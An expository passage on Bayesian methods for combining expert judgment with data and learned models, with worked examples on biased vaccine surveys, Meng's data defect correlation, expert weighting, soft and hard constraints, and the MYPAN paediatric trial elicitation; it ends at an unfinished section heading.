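# Combining expert judgment with learned models when the data mislead

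## Experts, data and learned models: the basic ideas

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples, such as past patients and whether they survived, or past answers and how people rated them. Experts know about the same subjects from training and experience, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed many ways to combine the two sources. Either source can be wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia. Doctors knew not to act on this, because asthmatics had survived thanks to the intensive care they got. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019) revisits a trial in which a drug did not protect people with HIV from a brain infection,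 though all five experts had expected it to.

Brownstein and colleagues use "judgment" for an assessment based on knowledge and evidence, and they avoid "opinion", which can rest on preference alone. An outsider often can't tell which of the two an expert is offering, and finding out is much of the work of consulting experts.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics offers the standard way to combine a belief with data. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that states what someone believes about an unknown quantity θ before using the data at hand. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data y for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the belief that a person with that prior should hold after seeing the data:

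$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

A prior can come from earlier studies, from a deliberate choice to assume very little, or from a person. When it comes from a person, the analyst has to elicit it. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines elicitation as a structured process for drawing out what a person knows and expressing it as probability distributions.

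An expert's best guess is not enough without a measure of its uncertainty. Brownstein and colleagues describe a computer model that estimates how much carbon the vegetation of England and Wales absorbs. The scientists' instinct was to run it once with every input at its expected value, which gave 9.06 million tonnes for 2000. Statisticians instead gave the inputs probability distributions, some of which were elicited from experts, and the expected total fell to 7.46 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.55 million. The experts' best guesses had been close to the values at which plants grow best, so almost any departure from them lowered the total.

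The simplest useful case of updating has a normal (bell-shaped) prior and normal data. Let the prior have mean μ and variance τ², and let n observations, each with variance σ², have the average ȳ. The posterior is then normal as well, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + n\bar{y}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive this for σ² = 1. The result is easier to understand in terms of precision, which is one over the variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's precision, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains for a single observation. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data, each weighted by its precision.

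Suppose an expert estimates a quantity at 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her variance is 0.25, so her precision is 1/0.25 = 4. Twelve measurements, each with variance 1, have a mean of 12 and a combined precision of 12. The posterior then has a precision of 4 + 12 = 16, a mean of (4 × 10 + 12 × 12) / 16 = 11.5, and a standard deviation of 0.25. Her prior carries as much information as four measurements, so its effective sample size is 4.

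If the same expert instead claims a standard deviation of 0.1, her precision jumps to 100 and the posterior mean drops to about 10.2. The extra weight comes entirely from how sure she claims to be, because the formula has no term for her past accuracy. The formula for the posterior variance also contains neither μ nor ȳ, so the posterior would have been just as narrow if she had said 12 and agreed with the measurements. A reader who sees only the final answer and its margin of error therefore can't tell that she and the measurements disagreed.

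### Bias and variance

Data can be off in two ways. Variance is scatter: measurements land above and below the truth, and the errors tend to cancel. Bias is an error that points the same way every time. If each of n independent measurements has bias b and variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the second term contains n, so collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the scatter toward zero but does not change the bias.

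Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and its 95% intervals were too narrow to see on a chart. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated it by 14 points. A panel of about 1,000 people, which recruited by post and lent tablets to members without internet access, was off by about 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

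Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly has variance 0.25, so a random sample of m people has an expected squared error of 0.25/m. This equals the survey's squared error, 0.17², when m is about 9.

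Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, the expert is right that the true value is 10, and the instrument reads 2 too high. After 12 measurements the posterior mean is 11.5. After 396 it is 11.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the extra data have moved the estimate further from the truth and made it look five times as certain. If instead the true value is 12 and the expert is wrong, the same 396 measurements almost completely correct her mistake. Ordinary updating therefore corrects an expert's mistake when there are enough sound data, but it doesn't correct for biased data unless someone includes the possible bias in the likelihood, which usually takes an expert who suspects it.

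Experts have bias and variance too. Averaging a panel's judgments reduces the scatter between its members but leaves any error they share. When all the members are biased in the same direction, as in the HIV trial, their agreement is weak evidence.

### Three kinds of expert input

A cancer surgeon may believe that 60% of patients with a certain tumour survive for five years. She may want a rule that a model's predicted number of cancerous lymph nodes never falls as the tumour gets larger. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to build knowledge into models, gives a surgeon's experience of this sort as one example. She may also hold that two extra months of life are not worth one more month in hospital.

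The survival figure is a belief about a fact, which anyone can check by counting the survivors after five years. One forecast proves little, but over many forecasts, the things she calls 60% likely should happen about 60% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) want to limit structured elicitation to questions whose answers could be verified, at least hypothetically. They treat value judgments as a separate task but acknowledge that facts and values are often entangled in practice.

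The lymph-node rule limits how a model may behave. An auditor can check whether the model obeys it, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one. This rule rests on a factual belief that data could in principle test, but if the surgeon proposed it because she distrusts the hospital's records, those records are a poor test. Other rules, such as a ban on using a patient's race, may rest on law or ethics, in which case no medical outcome would refute them.

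Her view about the month in hospital is a judgment of what is good. A trial can establish whether the treatment adds two months, but not whether two months are worth it. We can check that judgment only indirectly, such as by seeing whether she judges the same case the same way twice and whether her patients agree with her. Ordinary scoring against outcomes therefore works only for beliefs about facts, and experts who score well on those have not shown that their rules or values deserve the same trust.

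### Predictive models, policies and value models

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns a forecast. For example, it might take a patient's age, pulse and blood test results and return the probability that the patient will die.

A policy maps situations to actions, such as admitting a patient or sending them home. A chatbot is also a policy, since it maps a conversation to a reply. An accurate forecast can still lead to a harmful policy, because acting on the forecast may change the conditions that made it accurate.

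A value model scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. The main kind is the reward model, which developers train on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

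The human judgments usually come as choices between two answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard link between such choices and scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. If the judges consistently favor long answers, the model learns to reward length, and the final step then pushes the policy toward long answers. As with other biased data, more comparisons from the same judges average out their random errors but not the preferences they share.

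### Soft and hard constraints

An expert rule can be a hard constraint, which a model must always satisfy, or a soft constraint, which enough contrary evidence or estimated reward can outweigh.

The common way to impose a soft constraint is to add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the form that von Rueden and colleagues describe, leaving out a standard term that discourages needless complexity, the model minimises

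$$\lambda_l \cdot (\text{error on the data}) + \lambda_k \cdot (\text{violation of the rule})$$

The two weights set a fixed trade-off between fitting the data and following the expert. That is sensible if the rule is a preference or a rough generalisation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, partly because it weakens accountability. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest.

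They also show that the right weight may not exist. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best permitted answer is x = π/6. If a penalty with weight c replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x. Any c below 1 then gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is well below it. No value of c gives π/6. A suitable weight does exist for convex problems, where the functions involved curve like a bowl, but problems involving neural networks are rarely convex.

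A related problem is that penalising a policy for breaking a rule may not stop it from doing so. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, gives an example. Suppose a risky action brings extra reward g and breaks a rule with probability ε, and each violation subtracts a penalty M from the reward. A policy that maximises expected reward takes the action whenever g is greater than εM. With g = 10 and ε = 1/1000, it still takes the action when the penalty is 5,000. Setting M above 10,000 would prevent this, but the designer would need to know g and ε for every situation the policy might meet, and very large penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to learn from. *SARC* instead proposes removing hard constraints from the reward and enforcing them in the system's architecture.

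Priors can also be soft or hard. The normal prior in the worked example is soft, because enough measurements will move the posterior to any value. A prior that gives zero probability to every value above 11 is hard. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, so those values keep zero probability after any number of measurements averaging 12.

The choice between soft and hard constraints depends on whether one worries more about errors in the data or errors by the expert. A hard constraint keeps the expert's judgment in place however much biased data accumulates, but it also keeps her mistakes. With a soft constraint, good data can correct those mistakes, but enough biased data can also override her correct judgments. The label "hard" needs some care because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

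### Where expert judgment enters

von Rueden and colleagues sort the methods for predictive models by where the knowledge goes in: the training data, the set of models under consideration, the learning algorithm, or a check on the finished model's output. Once decisions and values are in view as well, five points of entry matter most.

| Point of entry | What the expert supplies | What becomes of her mistake |
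|---|---|---|
| The prior | A distribution for an unknown quantity | Sound data dilute it, more slowly the surer she claimed to be |
| The model's structure | Variables, equations or rules | It affects every prediction that the rule touches; data can correct it only if the rule is soft |
| The single decision | An override, meaning her judgment in place of the model's output for one case | It affects that case, and others if she repeats it |
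| The value model | Judgments of which outcomes or answers are better | Training pushes the policy toward it |
| The policy | Limits on what the policy may do | A needless ban costs reward wherever it applies; a missing one leaves the harm possible |

Expert judgment enters an analysis even when nobody plans for it. Brownstein and colleagues, who include both Bayesians and frequentists (statisticians who work without priors), point out that an analysis with no prior still depends on someone's choice of model and estimator. Using a flat prior was also an expert judgment in the Bayesian reanalysis of the HIV trial, where the clinicians and statisticians decided that nobody knew enough about the effect of patients' immune-cell counts to justify an informative one.

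## When an expert's estimate should outweigh the data

Ordinary updating gives an expert's estimate less weight with every new observation, even when the observations share a bias. The estimate should keep some weight when the expert knows something about how the data were produced that the data don't show.

### Four ways data mislead

Selection bias arises when the cases in a dataset differ from the cases someone wants to know about. For example, companies that run AI systems often have people grade the conversations that drew a complaint or a flag. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the graded conversations alone cannot validate assumptions about this selection. A support manager may know that satisfied users almost never write in, though no graded conversation shows it.

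Confounding by treatment mixes up the effect of a treatment with the reasons for giving it. The pneumonia model, for example, predicted lower risk for patients with asthma because they received intensive care. Doctors know who gets intensive care and why, even if nobody records the reason. Partial knowledge can help too. *Adjustment for unmeasured confounding through informative priors for the confounder-outcome relation* simulates studies in which researchers have measured one confounder and missed another. Vague priors had little effect, but an informative prior on how strongly the measured confounder affects the outcome reduced the bias substantially. A more precise prior reduced it further, as long as it was correct.

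Even official records can contain measurement error. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s first count of vaccinations for any given day was too low because some reports arrived late. Someone who knows about the delay won't mistake a dip in the last few days for falling demand.

The last problem is that the data can come from a different setting than the one where people use the result. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalyse studies of anti-D, a treatment given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to protect their later babies from a blood disease. The doses and populations in the studies differed from those in the UK, where health officials had to decide whether to offer the treatment routinely. A clinician may have good reasons to think that a different dose matters a lot or hardly at all, even if no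 study compared the doses.

### The vaccine surveys and Meng's formula

The three vaccine surveys of 2021 show that a large sample does little to correct selection bias. The Facebook survey had 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate was much further from the official count than the estimate from a panel of about 1,000 people.

An expert on surveys could have spotted part of the problem. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, so adults with no education beyond high school made up only 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of the population. All three surveys found that people without a degree were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship, which is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. Neither of the big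 surveys asked about it.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When the researchers reweighted one wave of the small panel using only the Facebook survey's age and gender groups, the panel's estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. But two of three other small and medium-sized online surveys also missed the official count, so a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy.

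Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Let N be the size of the population, n the size of the sample, and Y the answer that each person would give. Let R be 1 for people whose answer the survey records and 0 for everyone else. The sample average then differs from the population average by the covariance of R and Y divided by n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

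$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between the answer and being in the sample.

Even a very small correlation can produce a large error. If a survey reaches one adult in a thousand, the square root is about 32, and for a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, which is roughly the error in the Facebook survey. In a simple random sample from 250 million adults, chance alone decides who is included, and the correlation is typically around 0.00006. Random sampling keeps ρ this small by design, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that other samples don't guarantee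 this.

If the correlation stayed at 0.01, the survey would need answers from 50 million people, a fifth of all adults, to reduce the error to one percentage point. But if the survey invites more people in the same way, the same groups keep answering at the same relative rates, so the correlation rises as the sample grows and the error stays the same. The reported margin of error still shrinks, which makes people more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong. Meng named this the big data paradox.

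*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) finds the same pattern in a survey of 60,000 Americans that underestimated Donald Trump's vote in the 2024 presidential election. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but by Meng's formula none was worth more than a random sample of 22. California's 4,035 respondents were worth 13, and Wyoming's 88 were worth 17. The usual confidence intervals were wide enough to contain the actual result in the smallest states, but in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, the estimate was more than ten standard errors from the result.

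### The expert's weight when the data may be biased

Suppose a survey and an expert both estimate the same quantity. The survey's error has two parts: sampling scatter, with variance σ²/n, and a bias of unknown size. Let t be the standard deviation of the biases that seem plausible. (If the bias probably runs in one direction, the analyst first subtracts the expected amount, so that what remains is centred on zero.) The survey's total error variance is then

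$$A = t^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Let B be the expert's error variance, and let the combined estimate give weight w to the expert and 1 − w to the survey. If their errors are independent, the error variance of the combination is w²B + (1 − w)²A. This is smallest where its derivative, 2wB − 2(1 − w)A, equals zero, so the best weight is

$$w = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

This is the usual weighting by precision, with t² added to the survey's variance. As n grows, σ²/n approaches zero and the expert's weight falls toward t²/(t² + B), which is zero only if t is zero.

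For example, suppose a survey has 250,000 responses, with σ = 0.5 and t = 0.10, and the expert's standard error is 0.05. Then A is 0.010001, B is 0.0025, and the expert gets a weight of 0.8. An analyst who ignores the possible bias would give her a weight of 0.0004. If the survey result is 0.70 and the expert's estimate is 0.55, the combined estimate is 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.045. The analyst who ignores bias would report 0.70, with a standard error of 0.001. The sample size comes from the Facebook survey, but the two estimates, the expert's standard error and t are invented.

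One expert can outweigh a quarter of a million survey responses because, under these assumptions, the survey can never be worth more than 25 random responses. A random sample of 25 people has an error variance of 0.25/25 = 0.01, which equals t². The expert's variance of 0.0025 makes her estimate worth 100 random responses, so her weight is 100/125. Cutting the survey to 1,000 responses would barely change that weight.

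### When the expert shares the data's errors

The calculation assumed that the expert's errors have nothing to do with the survey's. But perhaps she arrived at her estimate partly by reading earlier waves of the same survey. If the two errors have covariance C, the best weight on the expert becomes

$$w = \frac{A-C}{A+B-2C}$$

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent formula for combining a small randomised trial with a large set of observational records, in which the squared bias replaces t².

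With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, C is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0025, the same as B. The expert's weight is then 0.0075/0.0075 = 1, so the survey adds nothing. This is true even though the survey contaminated the expert's estimate, because she is still assumed to be the more accurate of the two, and the survey now mostly repeats an error that her estimate already contains in a smaller form.

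If the correlation is higher still, the survey's weight turns negative. At 0.8 the formula gives 0.50, which is below both estimates. This happens because the survey has more of the shared error than she does, so the gap between them shows which way she is probably wrong too. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) works through a case with the same two-to-one ratio of standard errors, in which the combined variance drops to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Relying on this is risky. If an analyst assumes a correlation of 1 and the true figure is 0.5, the result has a standard error of 0.10, twice that of the expert alone. When the correlation is uncertain, it is safer to cap the expert's weight at 1.

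All of this takes the expert's standard error of 0.05 as given, and an expert who learned only from the flawed data can't be that accurate. Her error contains the survey's whole bias plus some error of her own, with variance v. Then C = t² and B = t² + v, and her weight shrinks to

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n + v}$$

which is the negligible weight of an analyst who ignores bias. No choice of weights corrects the bias in this case, and the standard error of the combination can't fall below t. If she and the survey agree on 0.70, they may both be 10 points off.

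The source of an expert's belief therefore matters. A doctor who has seen asthmatics go straight to intensive care knows something that the table of deaths omits, and that even a senior doctor could not learn from the table alone.

Consulting more people with the same background doesn't solve this. According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a large group of equally good experts is worth no more than 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts are worth about two independent ones. Zou and Liu (2026) prove in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* that if estimates with a common bias are pooled as if they were independent, the result converges on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

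### When the data are sound and the expert is wrong

Now suppose that the data have no bias and the expert is mistaken. There are n observations with standard deviation σ. Her prior has standard deviation s, and its centre is off by d. The posterior mean gives her prior the weight p = σ²/(σ² + ns²), so its expected squared error is

$$p^2 d^2 + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a flat prior, the estimate is simply the average of the observations, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. Comparing the two and simplifying shows that the expert's prior does better only if

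$$n\,(d^2 - 2s^2) < \sigma^2$$

An expert's prior improves the estimate at any sample size if her error d is no more than about 1.4 times her own standard deviation s (d² ≤ 2s²). If her error is larger, her prior helps only up to a sample size of n = σ²/(d² − 2s²), a crossover point that Zou and Liu derive for regression models.

With σ = 1, d = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the expert's prior helps until there are about six observations and does harm after that. The harm is greatest at around 37 observations, where the expected squared error is nearly twice that of the plain average, and then shrinks as the data outweigh the prior. Her confidence is as much at fault as her estimate, because a prior with the same wrong centre but a stated standard deviation of 0.36 would have helped at every sample size.

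Allowing for data bias takes away this protection. Suppose the survey in the earlier example was unbiased and the true share is 0.70. The analyst who set t at 0.10 will report 0.58, no matter how many more people respond. A positive t limits how far data can move an expert's estimate, whether it is the data or the estimate that is wrong.

### Quantities that the data cannot identify

The expert's weight never reaches zero because the responses provide information only about the sum of the true share and the bias. A true share of 0.55 with a bias of 0.15 leads people to give the same answers as a true share of 0.70 with no bias. The likelihood is therefore the same for both, and under Bayes' rule their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. Statisticians call the true share non-identified, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine its value.

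The same problem comes up whenever researchers estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary medical records. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) writes the logarithm of the observed risk ratio as the true effect plus a term for confounding. Researchers can't separate the two using the records alone, so their estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how strong the confounding is likely to be.

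Data often narrow a quantity to a range without determining its value. Suppose 60% of people answer a survey and 70% of those are vaccinated. Respondents contribute 0.42 to the overall vaccinated share and nonrespondents contribute between 0 and 0.40, so the true share is between 0.42 and 0.82. An expert who thinks half of the nonrespondents are vaccinated would estimate 0.62. The survey data rule out an estimate of 0.90, but they give no reason to prefer 0.50 to 0.80. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves the general result that, with enough data, the data determine the region and the prior determines the probabilities within it. The region can be very wide. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which allowing for the unknown views of people who didn't respond raised one poll's margin of error from about 3% to about 49%.

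In *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion*, Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026) model two curves, one for how outcomes really depend on a patient's characteristics and treatment, and one for how they appear to depend on them in observational records. The analyst sets one number, the prior correlation between the curves. At 1, the records count as fully reliable, and at 0, they carry no information about the real effect. Below 1, some uncertainty remains however many records there are. At 0.9, for example, unlimited records would still leave 19% of the prior variance in the true curve (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

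A randomised trial estimates the true curve directly because chance decides who gets the treatment. The gap between the trial's estimate and the one from the records then reveals the confounding, assuming the patients in the trial are comparable to those in the records.

### Where the figure for data bias comes from

Everything depends on t, and t looks like one more expert guess, possibly made by the same expert who gains weight from it. In the survey example, the choice of t determines the answer almost completely:

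| t | Weight on the expert | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The objection is correct, but it also applies to leaving t out, which amounts to setting t to zero. Zero is also a guess, and it was a very bad one for the Facebook survey.

An analyst can at least show how much the guess matters. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to this kind of analysis, recalculates the result over a grid of values for the quantity that the data can't identify. Sometimes the choice of value doesn't matter. Using synthetic data, Dimitriou and colleagues combined a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide with health records, and the trial's conclusion held at every level of trust in the records.

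Another common approach is to find the smallest violation of the assumptions that would reverse the conclusion. Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, object that this violation may be wildly implausible, such as a population in which family incomes rise while education falls. They instead build a prior from violations found in health surveys and earlier studies. This is easiest for differences between populations, which researchers can observe. Unmeasured confounding is by definition not in the records, so estimating it depends more on judgment.

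If experts have to supply t, they can do it in small steps. Turner and colleagues first had assessors describe an ideal version of each anti-D study. The assessors then compared the real study with the ideal one, and the ideal one with the decision at hand, and marked a plausible range for each source of bias. Adding up the resulting variances gives each study its own version of A. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance. It mostly added uncertainty, but it also made the treatment look slightly better, so it did more than discount weak studies.

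Data on past errors can replace some of this guesswork. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, used 866 trials from 64 earlier reviews to estimate how far results shift when a trial has flaws in its randomisation or blinding. They also asked 12 assessors to judge the bias in particular trials. On average, the assessors' ranges for the bias were widest when they worked from the trial descriptions alone and narrowest when they picked out parts of the historical distribution. The study had no true answers to check against, so we don't know whether the narrower ranges were more accurate. Using the historical figures also requires the strong assumption that biases in new trials resemble those in old ones.

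Election results make it possible to measure a survey's error. Chooi took the average data defect correlation from the 2016 election and used it to correct the 2024 survey, with no information from after the vote. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi attributes much of the improvement to the similarity of the bias in the two elections and warns that the bias may shift. It can shift quickly. The Facebook survey was only a few points off in January 2021, but an analyst who had estimated t from that error would have trusted the survey far too much by May.

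The most direct check is a small random sample taken at the same time as the big survey. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of at most 0.025 on a yes-or-no question, so comparing it with the survey gives the survey's current bias to within about 5 percentage points. But Oberst and colleagues point out that when the two samples are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the quantity itself. They also explain why no rule for combining the two estimates can beat the unbiased one at every possible size of bias. In one of their simulations, most rules did worst when the bias was three to five times the standard error of the unbiased estimate, which is large enough to cause serious error but still hard to detect.

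For the national figure, the 400 people could almost replace the 250,000. The large survey would still be useful for questions that need many respondents, such as differences between states, but only if its bias is about the same everywhere. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking. Subtracting one national correction from every state would not have changed the survey's ranking.

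## Turning what an expert knows into a prior

The calculations in the last section started from an expert's estimate and a figure for her uncertainty, but most experts have never written down either. They think about patients or machines rather than the parameters of a statistical model, so an analyst who wants a prior has to ask questions experts can answer and work out which distribution the answers imply.

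### The MYPAN elicitation

Polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million and is almost always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. Researchers set up the MYPAN trial to test whether a less toxic drug, mycophenolate, works nearly as well. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, calculate that a conventional trial would need 513 children on each drug and well over 30 years to recruit them. They expected to recruit 40, so they planned to combine the trial's results with a prior from a two-day meeting of 15 specialists.

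The organisers first chose quantities that the specialists could picture. For cyclophosphamide, they used the proportion of children who go into remission within six months, p_C. To compare the drugs, their statistical model uses the log-odds ratio, where p_M is the remission rate on mycophenolate:

$$\theta = \log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M} - \log\frac{p_C}{1-p_C}$$

This is zero if the drugs work equally well and negative if mycophenolate is worse. Most doctors find differences between rates easier to think about, so the organisers asked about those instead.

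Next, as training, the specialists briefly saw a jar of 60 pink and black blocks. They stated the most likely proportion of pink blocks and a value they were 75% sure the true proportion exceeded. Volunteers then drew blocks from a bag, five at a time, while a screen showed how each draw changed the posterior.

Each specialist then answered four questions alone. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, give the wording, which amounts to this:

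1. What is the remission rate on cyclophosphamide?
2. What rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds?
3. What is the chance that the rate on mycophenolate is higher?
4. What is the chance that the rate on cyclophosphamide is higher by more than 10 percentage points?

Ten points was the largest loss of effectiveness that the organisers would accept in exchange for a safer drug.

A statistician then showed each specialist the curves that her answers implied and let her change the answers until the curves looked right. Two extra questions about mycophenolate checked whether her answers were consistent. The specialists then explained their answers to the group, starting with those who had given extreme ones. One put the chance that mycophenolate works better at 63%, another at no more than 20%. Some changed their answers because they had misread a question, others because a colleague had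 persuaded them. After thinking it over overnight, the group settled on 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

### From four answers to two distributions

The first two answers determine a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. Its peak is at (a − 1)/(a + b − 2). Placing the peak at 0.7 and a quarter of the probability below 0.5 gives Beta(3.6, 2.1). This prior is vague, with a 90% interval from 0.30 to 0.91.

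The other two answers determine a normal distribution for θ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If mycophenolate has a 30% chance of being better, 30% of the distribution must be above zero, so μ = −0.52σ. A computer then searches for the σ that gives cyclophosphamide a 30% chance of being better by more than 10 points. The result is σ = 0.5 and μ = −0.26.

Few doctors can tell whether a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log-odds scale is large or small, so the statisticians converted the prior into an effective sample size, counted in patients. If the true remission rate is p, one patient provides information p(1 − p) about the log-odds of remission, which averages about 0.20 over the Beta(3.6, 2.1) prior. The prior variance of the log-odds is about 0.93, so the prior's precision is about 1.08. Dividing this by 0.20 gives an effective sample size of about 5 patients.

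A trial with n patients on each drug would estimate θ, which measures the difference between the drugs, with a variance of roughly 1/(0.2n) + 1/(0.2n) = 10/n. That equals the prior variance of 0.25 when n is 40. The exact calculation by Hampson and colleagues gives 39 patients on each drug.

The specialists were therefore unsure how many children recover on either drug but fairly sure that the drugs perform similarly. Their prior for the difference carried as much information as data from 78 children, nearly twice as many as the trial hoped to recruit. Yet nobody had ever run a randomised trial in children with this disease, and a doctor could join the panel after seeing an average of one case every two years. The prior would have been even stronger if the specialists had not lowered their stated certainty after seeing the effective sample size.

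On the second day, the organisers added data from MYCYC, an unpublished trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients, mostly adults, with a related disease. Before revealing the results, they asked the specialists how remission rates in the two groups of patients were likely to compare, so that the specialists couldn't call the data relevant only if they liked the outcome. Their answers gave little weight to the 70 patients on each drug, raising the effective sample size only from 5 to 17 for the remission rate and from 39 to 48 per drug for the difference between the drugs. The most likely remission rates became 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate.

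The MYCYC figures may have been unreliable. The specialists saw remission rates of 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate, but a later review, *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, reports 61% and 67%. The two sets may use different definitions of remission.

### What the trial added

*Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa* reports a trial that recruited 11 children between 2015 and 2018. Remission occurred in 4 of 6 children on mycophenolate and 4 of 5 on cyclophosphamide. The posterior estimates of the remission rates were 71% and 75%, compared with 71% and 74% before the trial.

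The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2021) gives an odds ratio of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.88. The specialists' first-day prior already implied an interval from 0.29 to 2.05. Data from the 11 children alone would give an odds ratio of 0.5, with a rough interval from 0.03 to 8. The trial report's conclusion that the two drugs have similar remission rates therefore comes almost entirely from the specialists and the MYCYC patients.

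With only 11 children, the posterior would probably have stayed close to the prior even if the specialists were wrong, so the close match doesn't show that they were right. Even the planned 40 children would have provided only a weak test. Hampson and colleagues considered a rule that recommends mycophenolate if there is more than an 80% posterior probability that its remission rate is less than 10 percentage points worse. Under the prior, that probability was already 77%. If mycophenolate were actually 10 points worse, with a remission rate of 60% against 70%, the rule would still recommend it in 29% of trials with 40 children.

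Eliciting a prior made it possible to calculate how much the specialists' beliefs mattered. Without one, they would probably have gone on prescribing according to the same beliefs.

### Answers that imply a surprising prior

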